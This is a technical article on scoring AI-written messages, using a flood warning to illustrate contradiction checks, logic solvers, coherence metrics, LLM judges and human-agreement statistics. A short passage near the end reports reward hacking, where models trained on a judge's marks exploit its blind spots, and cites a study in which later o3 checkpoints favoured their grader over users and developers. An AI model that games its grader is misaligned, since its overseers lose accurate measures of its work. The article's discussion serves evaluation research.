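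The planted contradictions may be easier to find than real ones, since people wrote them to fit seven predefined types. But the program also found five contradictions that nobody had planted, three in the university's regulations and two in a US federal personnel manual, and the researchers confirmed them by hand.

The flood warning is harder than these cases. Sami and colleagues define a contradiction as two clauses that can apply to the same situation but that no single course of action can satisfy. By that definition, the flood warning is consistent, because anyone who leaves at 18:00 meets the 22:00 deadline and is gone before the peak. The fault is that the deadline implies leaving at 21:30 is early enough. To find it, a model must know that people should leave before the water is highest, which the message doesn't state.

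Stating it would not make the fault visible in pairs. Suppose the text contained these three sentences:

- The river will peak at 21:00.
- Residents must be out before the peak.
- Residents can stay until 22:00.

A program that compares sentences only in pairs will miss a contradiction among three sentences if any two of them can be true together. Checking every group of three would catch it, but a report of 100 sentences has 161,700 such groups, and some contradictions involve four or more sentences.

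A model that reads the whole message at once avoids this problem if it can follow the chain. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) includes a test of this ability. Ten models received contradictory descriptions of a fictional map, with as many relations as places. One way to build such a description is a loop, in which A lies north of B, B north of C, and C north of A. The models could either infer how two places were related or point out that the description was inconsistent. Over 380 samples, they noticed the inconsistency this often:

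| Model | Noticed the contradiction |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% |
| o1-mini | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B | 9% |

Among the commercial systems, the models that reason at length before answering did best. Since o4-mini is more than a year old, current leading models can probably handle short descriptions like these. However, the success rate doesn't measure how often a model would object to a consistent description, and the whole-document test above shows that a model can find most contradictions and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. These results may not apply to small models, which many organisations run to save money. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a benchmark of open-weight models, leaves open whether larger models detect contradictions better. It also raises the possibility that models notice a contradiction while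 reasoning but leave it out of the final answer.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) asks whether a document contradicts itself and uses a separate question for failures to follow instructions. The criteria for that second question exclude factual errors and internal logical problems unless they break an explicit instruction. Separating the questions in this way can keep a logical error from lowering a message's format score.

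### Translation into logic

A logic solver can find conflicts among any number of statements. It is a program that takes a set of formulas and determines whether they can all be true together. First-order logic, a common language for such formulas, describes objects, their properties and relations, and has symbols for "every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). The three sentences about the peak become:

peak = 21:00

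∀t (Acceptable(t) → t < peak)

Acceptable(22:00)

The second formula means that every acceptable departure time is before the peak. Together with the third, it gives 22:00 < peak. The first formula turns this into 22:00 < 21:00, which is false, so the solver reports a contradiction.

The weak point of this method is the translation from English into logic. If the translating model writes `Acceptable` in one formula and `Allowed` in another, the solver treats them as unrelated and finds no conflict. If it translates "can stay until 22:00" as "must stay until 22:00", it changes the message's meaning. A JSON record avoids most of this risk because its schema already fixes the names, so rules that compare fields are the simplest form of the same method. Sami and colleagues cite ALICE, a 2024 system that combines formal logic with a language model to find contradictions in software requirements,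 and that did better than a model with an unconstrained prompt.

Formulas can also serve for comparing a message with a reference. Siddiqi (2026), in *FOLBench*, translates both texts into first-order logic, turns each formula into a graph, and compares the graphs with six measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Predicate–argument alignment | who does what to whom |
| Quantifier scope | which part of the formula each "every" or "some" covers |
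| Variable binding | which "every" or "some" each variable belongs to |
| Logical equivalence | whether the formulas are identical after standard rewriting (1 or 0) |
| Tree edit distance | how many changes turn one formula into the other |
| Hungarian similarity | how well the parts match under the best pairing |

These measures can separate sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "Every bird can fly" and "Every bird cannot fly". But they do not test whether a message is internally consistent. If the reference also contained the 22:00 deadline, a message that copied the reference would get full marks.

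The formula for predicate–argument alignment also seems to miss swapped arguments, as when "Alice is Bob's parent" becomes "Bob is Alice's parent", although Siddiqi writes that the measure penalises them. As printed, the formula divides the number of shared arguments by the number in the reference. Both sentences contain Alice and Bob, so the swapped version would score 1 unless the software also checks positions.

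For the translation, Siddiqi trained a small version of the Phi-3.5 model. On FOLIO, a dataset of sentences paired with correct formulas, it scored 0.788 for logical equivalence, compared with 0.855 for GPT-4. If 0.788 were the share of sentences translated correctly, and errors were independent, the model would translate all five sentences of a short message correctly about 30% of the time (0.788⁵).

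The evidence that the six measures work is thin. Siddiqi took 2,836 sentence pairs from one dataset and 15,000 from another, removed 33 and 488 respectively by hand because of faulty translations, and applied the measures to the rest. An automatic scorer would have to score the removed pairs too. Siddiqi then grouped the scores separately within each label, such as "contradiction" or "entailment", and presents typical pairs from each group, so the groups cannot show that scores differ between labels. Siddiqi mentions a strong correlation with expert judgements in the abstract but gives no figure for it in the paper.

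### Order and reference

Automatic coherence scoring began with order and reference. In 2005, Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the entity grid, a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person, place or thing that the text mentions. Each cell records the grammatical role: S for subject, O for object, X for anything else, and a dash if the sentence doesn't mention it. The two sentences of the flood warning, leaving out figures and times, give this grid:

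| | river | Harlow Bridge | residents | Lower Town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The river at Harlow Bridge … | S | X | – | – |
| Residents of Lower Town … | – | – | S | X |

The program reads down each column and counts the transitions, such as from S to S or from S to a dash. A coherent text tends to keep mentioning its main subject from one sentence to the next, so some transitions are more common than in a jumbled text. A model learns the typical pattern by comparing each original text with a copy whose sentences have been shuffled.

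The flood warning has four different transitions, each occurring once, and no entity appears in both sentences. The sentences therefore look weakly connected in the grid, although any resident would understand that the river is the reason to leave. Correcting the deadline from 22:00 to 19:00 would not change the grid.

A newer test also shuffles sentences, but it needs no grid. It uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

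Perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Predictable text has a low perplexity. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, measure how much the perplexity rises when the sentences change places:

Continuous structure rate = (perplexity after shuffling − perplexity before) / perplexity before

Shuffling a connected explanation of a credit decision raised its perplexity from 15.10 to 22.89, an increase of 52%. When the explanation was a plain list of factors, shuffling raised perplexity from 4.65 to 6.49, an increase of 40%. A larger percentage increase suggests that the order carried meaning, but the difference here is modest and comes from one pair of texts and one random shuffle.

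The test suits a situation report better than an alert. The flood warning has only two possible orders, and both read well. A bullet list can also work well for a warning, but this measure treats weak links between sentences as a defect.

### Whether the conclusion follows

When a message gives reasons, a judge model can label how each step relates to what came before. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAMIND*, do this for the reasoning that models write when they answer questions about mental health. GPT-5 mini, as the judge, splits the reasoning into units and gives each unit one of six labels: entails, supports, refines, causes, contradicts or irrelevant. It also grades the whole chain on three levels:

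- 2 points: most units have a clear link to the context or to earlier units.
- 1 point: some links are weak or missing.
- 0 points: many units are disconnected, contradictory or unsupported.

Two rates come directly from the labels:

Contradiction rate = units labelled "contradicts" / all units

Irrelevance rate = units labelled "irrelevant" / all units

Suppose the flood warning came with this reasoning: "The river stands at 4.2 m. It will peak at 4.6 m at 21:00. Residents must be out before the peak. They can therefore stay until 22:00." The last of these four units conflicts with the two before it, so the contradiction rate is 1/4 = 0.25. The judge in *MIRAMIND* also compares each unit with the input. Given the source record, it should flag the false peak too, which would raise the rate to 2/4 = 0.50. A scorer has to withhold the source from the judge to measure coherence separately from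 information accuracy.

Xiao and colleagues scored a 5% sample of each model's answers and gave zero to any chain that led to a wrong answer. The average coherence score therefore can't exceed about twice the model's accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Ceiling (2 × accuracy) | Coherence score | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindora | 0.547 | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.510 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 4.1% |
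| LLaMA-4 | 0.488 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.461 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 2.1% |
| o4-mini | 0.459 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 1.0% |

The researchers trained Mindora, their own model, partly on a reward for consistent reasoning. All five coherence scores are close to their ceilings, so nearly every chain with a right answer received full marks, and the coherence score mostly repeats the accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 is slightly above its ceiling, probably because the accuracy comes from a different set of answers. The contradiction rate is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 has the second-highest coherence score in the table but contradicts itself about eight times as often as LLaMA-4.

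Two trained evaluators graded 100 chains independently and agreed on the coherence level for 85 of them. In an earlier pilot, the judge model's grade matched the level the evaluators had settled on after discussion for all 70 chains. This perfect agreement is surprising when people disagree on 15% of cases, and it may partly reflect how few chains were hard to grade. In one disputed case, a speaker had called a strong football performance a "terrible game", and a model repeated the phrase. The evaluators disagreed over whether the model was reporting the speaker's opinion or presenting it as fact. Judge models also have general weaknesses that affect any score of this kind.

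### Two cheap proxies

Some scorers avoid judges and count words such as "because" and "therefore" as signs of reasoning. Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025), in *Agoran*, do so in a system where AI agents negotiate over shares of a mobile network. Each agent sends its choice with a short justification, and a program scores the logic of that justification:

L = min(1, max(0, 1 − P + B₁ + B₂))

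P is a penalty for contradictions, such as a positive and a negative claim about the same thing. B₁ is a bonus for connecting words and structured reasoning, and B₂ is a bonus for mentioning the agent's goals. The designers wanted fixed rules that people can inspect, which is an advantage over a judge.

However, the bonuses in this formula can only cancel penalties, because a justification without contradictions already scores 1, the maximum. If the penalty were 0.2 and each bonus 0.1, an agent that contradicted itself could still get a perfect score by adding "because" and naming its goal. This flaw has a limited effect in *Agoran*, since this part makes up only 10% of the score labelled coherence, while the accuracy of the figures that agents quote makes up 80%.

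A connecting word also doesn't guarantee a connection. He and Martens give an example of an explanation that joins two facts with "However", although both facts lower a student's chance of passing. A program that counts connecting words would still give credit for that word. Cedro and Martens note that a text made up entirely of connecting words would have the highest possible share of them.

Perplexity is the other proxy that takes little compute. The theory is that a language model will give an illogical statement a lower probability, which raises its perplexity. *How good is my story?* (2024) tested this on explanations that include assumptions about why a factor matters. It replaced reasonable assumptions with unreasonable ones, and perplexity fell in only five cases, so the measure usually detected the change. But the setting was idealised, and according to He and Martens, the measure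 stopped working when the assumptions were inside full paragraphs. In their own pilot, they found negligible differences in perplexity between original and revised explanations, so they dropped the measure.

This is partly because one wrong word changes the perplexity of a whole message only slightly. If the model gives a wrong deadline half the probability of the right one, and each word counts as one token, the error multiplies the perplexity of the 25-word flood warning by exp(ln 2 / 25), an increase of 2.8%. In a 500-word report, the increase is 0.14%, far less than an unusual place name might cause. Repetition also lowers perplexity, which is why the plain list of credit factors scored 4.65 and the better explanation 15.10.

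A message can therefore pass both tests and still conflict with itself. "Because the river will peak at 21:00, residents should leave by 22:00" has a connecting word, correct grammar and ordinary vocabulary, but its deadline falls an hour after the peak. Both tests measure the style of reasoning, which language models reproduce easily.

He and Martens instead had a language model review each explanation and propose edits. It found faults, such as a factor described as the most influential but as only "slightly" raising the chance of passing. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the edits made the two designs that included this reviewer less accurate about the ranking of the factors on four of five datasets. The order of sentences in these explanations usually shows which factor matters most, so reordering them for better flow can change the facts. A reviewer that sees only the message could likewise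 remove the conflict in the flood warning by moving the peak from 21:00 to 23:00. The warning would then satisfy all three rules but contain one more false fact.

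## What goes right and wrong when a language model is the judge?

An LLM judge consists of a language model, a prompt that describes what to assess, and a small program that reads the answer. Several of the methods above rely on one, for example to decide whether two names refer to the same company. A judge can apply almost any criterion people can put into words, and it needs no training data of its own. But it can make mistakes that a schema validator never makes, such as giving the same message different marks on two runs.

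### Building a judge

Here is a prompt that asks a single question about the flood warning:

```text
Below are a source record and a flood warning written from it.
Does the warning name every area that the source record names?

yes:    every area in the record appears in the warning
no:     at least one area is missing
unsure: the record does not make clear which areas are affected

Reply in JSON. In "reason", compare the two lists of areas.
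Then put yes, no or unsure in "answer".
```

The designer first decides what the judge sees besides the message. The judge should see only the message when scoring logical coherence, but it also needs the source record or a reference message when scoring information accuracy. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025) showed their judge the user's request, a correct answer and the generated answer, with a short comment on whether the correct answer was the only acceptable one. Without such a comment, a judge may penalise a different but correct wording.

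The rubric defines each mark on the scale. Suppose the judge marks information accuracy from 1 to 5. If the mark depends on the share of correct facts, the flood warning might get a 3, because five of its eight facts are right. If a 1 means that acting on the message could endanger people, the same warning gets a 1.

The order of the answer matters too, because a model writes from left to right and its reasons can influence the verdict only if they come first. Putting the reason field before the answer field, as in the prompt above, keeps this order in JSON. Most models in Biskupski and Kleber's test could return JSON reliably.

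The program then reads the verdict. Some methods, such as G-Eval from 2023, use the probability that the model assigns to each possible mark:

Expected mark = sum of (each mark × its probability)

If a judge gives a 3 with probability 0.6, a 2 with 0.3 and a 1 with 0.1, the expected mark is 1.8 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.5. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, but averaging the marks from several runs gives an estimate of the expected mark. Four runs halve the random error of a single run. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a judge overlooking Mill Lane every time.

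### One mark, separate marks or a checklist

An overall mark is easy to produce, but a duty officer can't tell from a 3 out of 5 whether to fix a bracket or a deadline. Separate marks for each property are more useful, provided that a program rather than the judge combines them. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) tested whether judges' overall verdicts follow from the marks they give on separate factors, and found that many widely used judges don't apply their rubrics faithfully.

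A checklist goes further and replaces marks with yes-or-no questions. Here is one for the flood warning:

| Property | Question | Needed to answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Does the message satisfy the schema? | schema | yes |
| Format | Are all times in 24-hour form? | message | yes |
| Information | Is the current river level right? | source record | yes |
| Information | Is the forecast peak right? | source record | no |
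| Information | Does the message name every area? | source record | no |
| Information | Is the deadline for leaving right? | source record | no |
| Coherence | Is the peak at least as high as the current level? | message | yes |
| Coherence | Is the deadline before the peak? | message | no |

The warning scores 2/2 for format, 1/4 for information and 1/2 for coherence. Its information score is much lower than its recall of 5/8 because the checklist leaves out less important facts, such as the time of issue. The information score therefore depends on who chooses the questions, just as a precision score depends on how a program splits a text into claims.

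A judge may also answer the same question differently when it appears in a long list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules for the behaviour of AI assistants, simplified from a document by OpenAI. The judges checked each rule in a separate call, and then checked all 57 in one call. The rate of reported violations changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and almost always fell. In one conversation, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but no major violation when given the full list.

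The disagreement grew with the length of the list. The verdict on the whole list contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of conversations when there were two rules, and in 40–80% when there were 57. False alarms in the separate calls may explain part of this growth, because Liao and colleagues count a conversation as a violation if any single call reports one. If each call independently raised a false alarm 1% of the time, 57 calls would produce at least one in 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44% of conversations. The study has no correct answers to compare with, so it doesn't show which procedure is better.

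Asking one question per call at least makes each answer independent of the rest of the list. The flood checklist then needs up to eight calls instead of one, which is manageable for a single warning but adds up over thousands of reports.

### MESSALA, a judge for security reports

Security operation centres investigate alerts about possible cyberattacks and write reports on them. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built a judge for these reports at Panasonic. They first wrote a checklist based on 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. Spelling mistakes concerned the practitioners less than reports that list events without a conclusion or a next step. One item on the checklist, for example, is whether a report gives evidence for each observation.

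The judge, called MESSALA, handles each item in three stages:

1. A simple prompt gives the report a mark from 1 to 5.
2. A second prompt turns the item into about three points to look for in this particular report. If the report attributes an alert to maintenance work, these include whether it describes the work concretely and whether the timing fits.
3. The model marks the report on these points, compares the result with the mark from the first stage, and settles on a final mark with comments.

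Okada and colleagues compared the marks with those of experts on 755 items from 50 reports. The table shows the rank correlation with the experts and the root mean square error, a measure of the typical gap in points:

| Model | Rank correlation, simple prompt | Rank correlation, MESSALA | Error, simple prompt | Error, MESSALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
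| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

With the GPT-4.1 models, the extra stages hardly improved the ranking of the reports but made the marks much more realistic. The simple prompt gave marks that were too high, but a constant excess doesn't affect a rank correlation. A team could therefore use the simple prompt to find the worst reports, but not to apply a pass mark. Both methods used the checklist, so the comparison doesn't show how much the checklist helps.

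In a second test, the researchers weakened 44 good reports, for instance by keeping the conclusion but deleting the reasons for it. MESSALA's comments identified the defect clearly in 29 reports, partly in 9 and not at all in 6. The simple prompt's comments identified it clearly in only 16 and missed it completely in 13. However, one practitioner found that MESSALA's more detailed comments sometimes overemphasised minor issues. Checking ten items on a typical report with GPT-4.1 mini took 196 seconds and cost about four cents.

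The evidence is limited because all 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, and a language model wrote the other ten. The models are also at least a year old. The experts' marks are an uncertain standard too, since in a trial on ten reports, two raters agreed on whether an item was satisfied only a little more than 60% of the time.

### Variation between runs and prompts

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) asked 21 judges in March and April 2026 which of two answers was better. They ran 16 of the judges several times on the same items at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the judges' repeatability averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. Earlier work cited in the paper, including Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette*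 (2025), found that judges repeated their verdict over 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

A judge can give repeatable verdicts and still be biased. Qwen 3 8B was among the most repeatable judges, at 0.992, but it also had the strongest position bias, choosing the answer in one position about 69% of the time even though each answer appeared in both positions. For the typical judge, swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of JudgeBench items. Position bias doesn't arise when a judge scores one warning alone, but a team comparing warnings from two systems should show the judge each pair in both orders.

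Changing the prompt has less predictable effects. Liao and colleagues tried three prompts for judging the full list of rules. The first asked only for a verdict, the second encouraged the judge to go through the rules, and the third required it to answer each rule in JSON first. The third prompt brought verdicts closer to those from judging each rule separately for three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna, but moved them further away for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs to be tested again when the judge model changes.

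### Length, polish and related models

Studies disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with correlations below 0.011. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models on pairs that included an expanded version of an answer. Llama and two Gemini models preferred the longer version, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. The results probably differ because of the tests, since ordinary answers vary in many qualities besides length, while an expanded copy isolates length better.

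Layout had a larger effect in Soumik's study. The five judges' style preferences measured between 0.10 and 0.76, where 0 means no preference, and mostly favoured text with headings, bold type and lists over plain prose. A phone alert has to be plain text, so a judge with this preference could rank it below a formatted version with the same facts. Removing the formatting before judging would avoid this. Of the nine remedies Soumik compared, a combined one raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with the benchmark labels by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5.

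Some judges also give higher marks to text from their own model family. A study of peacebuilding reports shows how hard this is to separate from a general leniency. Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, had GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 write 60 reports on conflicts from news articles and databases. Two senior staff members of the United Nations Development Programme answered seven yes-or-no questions about each report, such as whether it seemed complete and avoided repetition. Three models then answered the same questions:

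| Judge | Points for GPT-4o's reports | Points for LLaMA 3's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 60–64% | 60–64% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% |
| Claude 2 | 95% | 98% |
| LLaMA 3 | 82% | 78% |

Every model gave higher scores than the experts did. GPT-4o gave its own reports a perfect score, but this may not be favouritism, because the experts also preferred its reports in 76% of direct comparisons. LLaMA 3 scored its own reports lower than its rival's. The results are therefore stronger evidence that model judges score too high than that they favour their own output.

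Nemkova and colleagues also report that the experts and the models found different weaknesses. The experts often answered no when asked whether at most 10% of a report was irrelevant, while the models answered no when asked whether more than 90% of it was relevant. These two questions are nearly equivalent, so the wording may explain that part of the difference. Only two experts took part, their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.54 to 0.57), and all three judges are old models.

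### Missed errors

FBI, a 2024 benchmark by Doddapaneni and colleagues, tests whether language models used as judges miss errors. It contains 2,400 answers that were deliberately made worse, for example by inserting a factual error. Five models commonly used as judges at the time missed the drop in quality more than half the time on average. They did better when they were also given a reference answer.

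JudgeBench presents pairs of answers, mostly to hard questions in fields such as mathematics and programming, of which one is correct. A judge that guesses is right about half the time, and GPT-4o did only slightly better in the original tests. Norman and colleagues ran newer judges on its 350 items:

| Judge | Released | Chose the correct answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
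| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 0.84 |

Judges have improved, and newer models may do better still. Some of the gain could come from the benchmark appearing in training data, as it has been public since 2024. A good result on one benchmark doesn't always carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. For a flood warning, correctness matters more than preference, so the JudgeBench ranking is the better guide.

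Finding a fault is also easier than naming it. Chirkova and colleagues asked models to describe the most important problem in each of 297 faulty outputs from tasks such as translation and question answering. GPT-4o named the same fault as a human annotator in 66.3% of cases, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did so in 30.7%. The models didn't have to decide whether a fault existed, which a judge of real messages must do first. Another model decided whether the descriptions matched, and it agreed with a person in 85–90% of cases on a test of 50.

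### Auditing a judge

In October 2026 Google published guidance on auditing LLM judges, which Lagonsin (2026) describes in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. The guidance recommends running a judge repeatedly on the same output, because large swings in its scores suggest an ambiguous rubric. It also recommends comparing the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most test items are good. Google advises using several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models.

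The last recommendation works only if the models make different mistakes. If two judges both wrongly rate a 22:00 deadline as reasonable, their agreement adds no evidence. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, proposes giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the National University of Singapore, found that a small set of human labels corrected judges' errors better than voting did. It also found that a model's general ranking didn't predict how well it caught wrong answers.

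It is less clear how many labels are enough. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* advises testing a judge on 30 to 50 human-rated examples. If one warning in ten is faulty, a set of 40 contains about four faulty warnings, and each one the judge misses lowers the measured detection rate by 25 percentage points. A team that mainly cares about missed errors should therefore add many more faulty warnings, for example by changing times and deleting areas in correct ones.

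### Training a system on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning can use a judge's marks as the reward, as Yao and colleagues did with a format checker. The model then learns to produce whatever raises the mark, even when the judge is wrong. If the judge gives higher marks to headings and confident wording, the model will add both to its warnings. If the judge never penalizes a missing area, the model gets no reward for including Mill Lane. The average mark rises in either case, so it no longer measures how good the warnings are. A team needs a separate check that isn't used in training, such as comparing the fields in code or having people read a sample.

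A model may also learn to seek the grader's approval itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Versions from later in the run sided with the grader more often.

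### What to leave to code

| Property | Leave to code | Use a judge for |
|---|---|---|
| Format | parsing, schema, length, required phrases | style rules that no program can express, such as plain language |
| Information | values that have a named field in the source | free text, equivalent wordings, the importance of omissions |
| Logical coherence | known relations between fields | conflicts in free text, unstated assumptions, weak reasoning |

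Code should handle almost all format checking, because a language model judge can at best match a validator. A validator gives the same result every time, costs almost nothing to run and doesn't favor longer or more polished messages.

How to check information accuracy depends on the source. For the JSON flood warning, code can compare all eight facts with the source. A situation report drawn from hundreds of documents needs a judge or a trained verifier, ideally one that checks each claim separately against the passage it comes from.

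A judge is most needed for logical coherence, because people can't write a rule for every conflict in advance. Its mistakes are also hardest to notice there, since there is no source value to compare with. Any relation that people can state, such as the deadline coming before the peak, should therefore be checked in code.

A language model and a program can also share one check. The model extracts the area and time as fields from "Residents of Lower Town should leave by 22:00", and the program compares the time with the 19:00 in the source record and the 21:00 peak given in the message. The model can still misread the sentence, but a person can see the extracted value and correct it.

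## How is agreement between a score and human readers measured?

A team tests whether a score is reliable by having people assess some of the scored messages and calculating how closely their verdicts match the program's. The calculation depends on whether the score is a yes or no from a format check, a mark from a judge, such as 1 to 5, or a benchmark's ranking of whole systems.

### Yes-or-no verdicts

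Suppose people and a metric each check 100 flood warnings and flag the faulty ones:

| | People pass | People flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Metric flags | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 warnings. But two raters who each flagged ten warnings at random would agree on 82 on average, because both would pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both would flag 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the agreement rises above chance:

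κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. As with the trained verifiers, the raw percentage is misleading when errors are rare. A program that passed every warning would agree with the readers on most of them but have a kappa of 0. It is more useful to know that this metric caught only four of the ten faulty warnings.

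Two rates describe a yes-or-no check more fully. The first, g, is the share of good messages it passes, and the second, b, is the share of bad messages it catches. In medical testing, such rates are called sensitivity and specificity. Their average is the balanced accuracy already used to compare verifiers, and Youden's J is g + b − 1. Here g is 84/90 = 0.93 and b is 0.40, so J is 0.33.

Kappa also changes with the share of bad messages, even if the check itself stays the same. Take a judge that passes 95% of good messages and catches 60% of bad ones:

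| Share of bad messages | Agreement with people | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77.5% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 94.3% | 0.27 | 0.55 |

For this reason, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend balanced accuracy for choosing between judges. In one of their cases, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
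| Violations caught | 63 | 47 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Kappa (from these counts) | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues prefer judge A because the difference a judge measures between two systems' pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.55, a true gap of 10 points appears as 5.5 points. Their argument applies to comparing systems, but a duty officer who has to investigate every flag might reasonably choose judge B, which raises about half as many false alarms.

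### Marks and continuous scores

For graded marks, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two scores for each message, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Spearman's ρ applies the same formula to ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

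In this formula, d is the difference between a message's two ranks and n is the number of messages. Here are five warnings with invented scores:

| Warning | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Automatic score | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Spearman's ρ is 1 − 6 × 2 / (5 × 24) = 0.90, because only A and B have swapped places. Pearson's r is lower, at 0.82, because the automatic score also rises unevenly.

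Weighted kappa penalises a constant error, which neither correlation detects, and it also takes the size of each disagreement into account:

Weighted κ = 1 − Σ(w × observed share) / Σ(w × share expected by chance)

The sums run over all pairs of marks, and w is often the squared difference between the two marks. A 4 against a 5 has a weight of 1 and a 1 against a 5 has a weight of 16, whereas plain kappa treats both disagreements alike. Some researchers use the absolute difference instead, so published results need to include the weights used.

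Coarse scales cause ties. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, point out that if people mark 100 items from 1 to 5, at least 20 items must share a mark. Rank correlations do not handle that many ties well.

Correlations also fall when most messages are good and the marks bunch at the top of the scale. Suppose people's marks have a variance of 1, and the judge's scores equal those marks plus random errors with a variance of 0.5. The correlation is √(1 / 1.5) = 0.82. If the variance of people's marks shrinks to 0.1, the same errors give √(0.1 / 0.6) = 0.41. A team can raise its correlation by adding some very bad messages to the test.

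Sometimes people give a yes or a no but the program gives a number, such as a verifier's probability that a claim is supported. Moving the pass mark up catches more faulty messages but also flags more good ones. The ROC curve plots the share of faulty messages caught against the share of good messages flagged, for every possible pass mark. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random faulty message scores lower than a random good one:

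AUC = (pairs in which the faulty message scores lower + half the ties) / all pairs of a faulty and a good message

If two faulty warnings score 0.3 and 0.7 and three good ones score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the good warning scores higher in five of the six good-faulty pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The AUC doesn't determine the pass mark, and Collot and colleagues advise choosing it with labelled messages that are not in the final test.

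| Type of score | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | the two rates g and b, or balanced accuracy; kappa for comparison with how well two people agree |
| Number, with people answering yes or no | AUC |
| Graded mark | weighted kappa for the marks themselves, Spearman for their order |
| Ranking of systems | Spearman or Pearson on the systems' averages |

### Single messages and whole systems

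Item-level agreement compares a metric's score with the human score for each message. System-level agreement first averages each set of scores over all of a system's messages, then compares the averages. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) uses SummEval, a collection of rated summaries with 100 from each of 16 systems. An item-level correlation can therefore use 1,600 pairs of scores, but a system-level correlation has only 16.

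System-level correlations are usually higher because averaging removes noise. Suppose that real differences between systems make up 10% of the variance in both people's marks and the metric's scores, and that the rest is noise the two don't share. On single messages, the correlation is 0.10. Averaging 100 messages per system divides the noise by 100:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 100) = 0.92

The metric would be a good guide to which system to buy and almost useless for deciding whether to send a particular warning.

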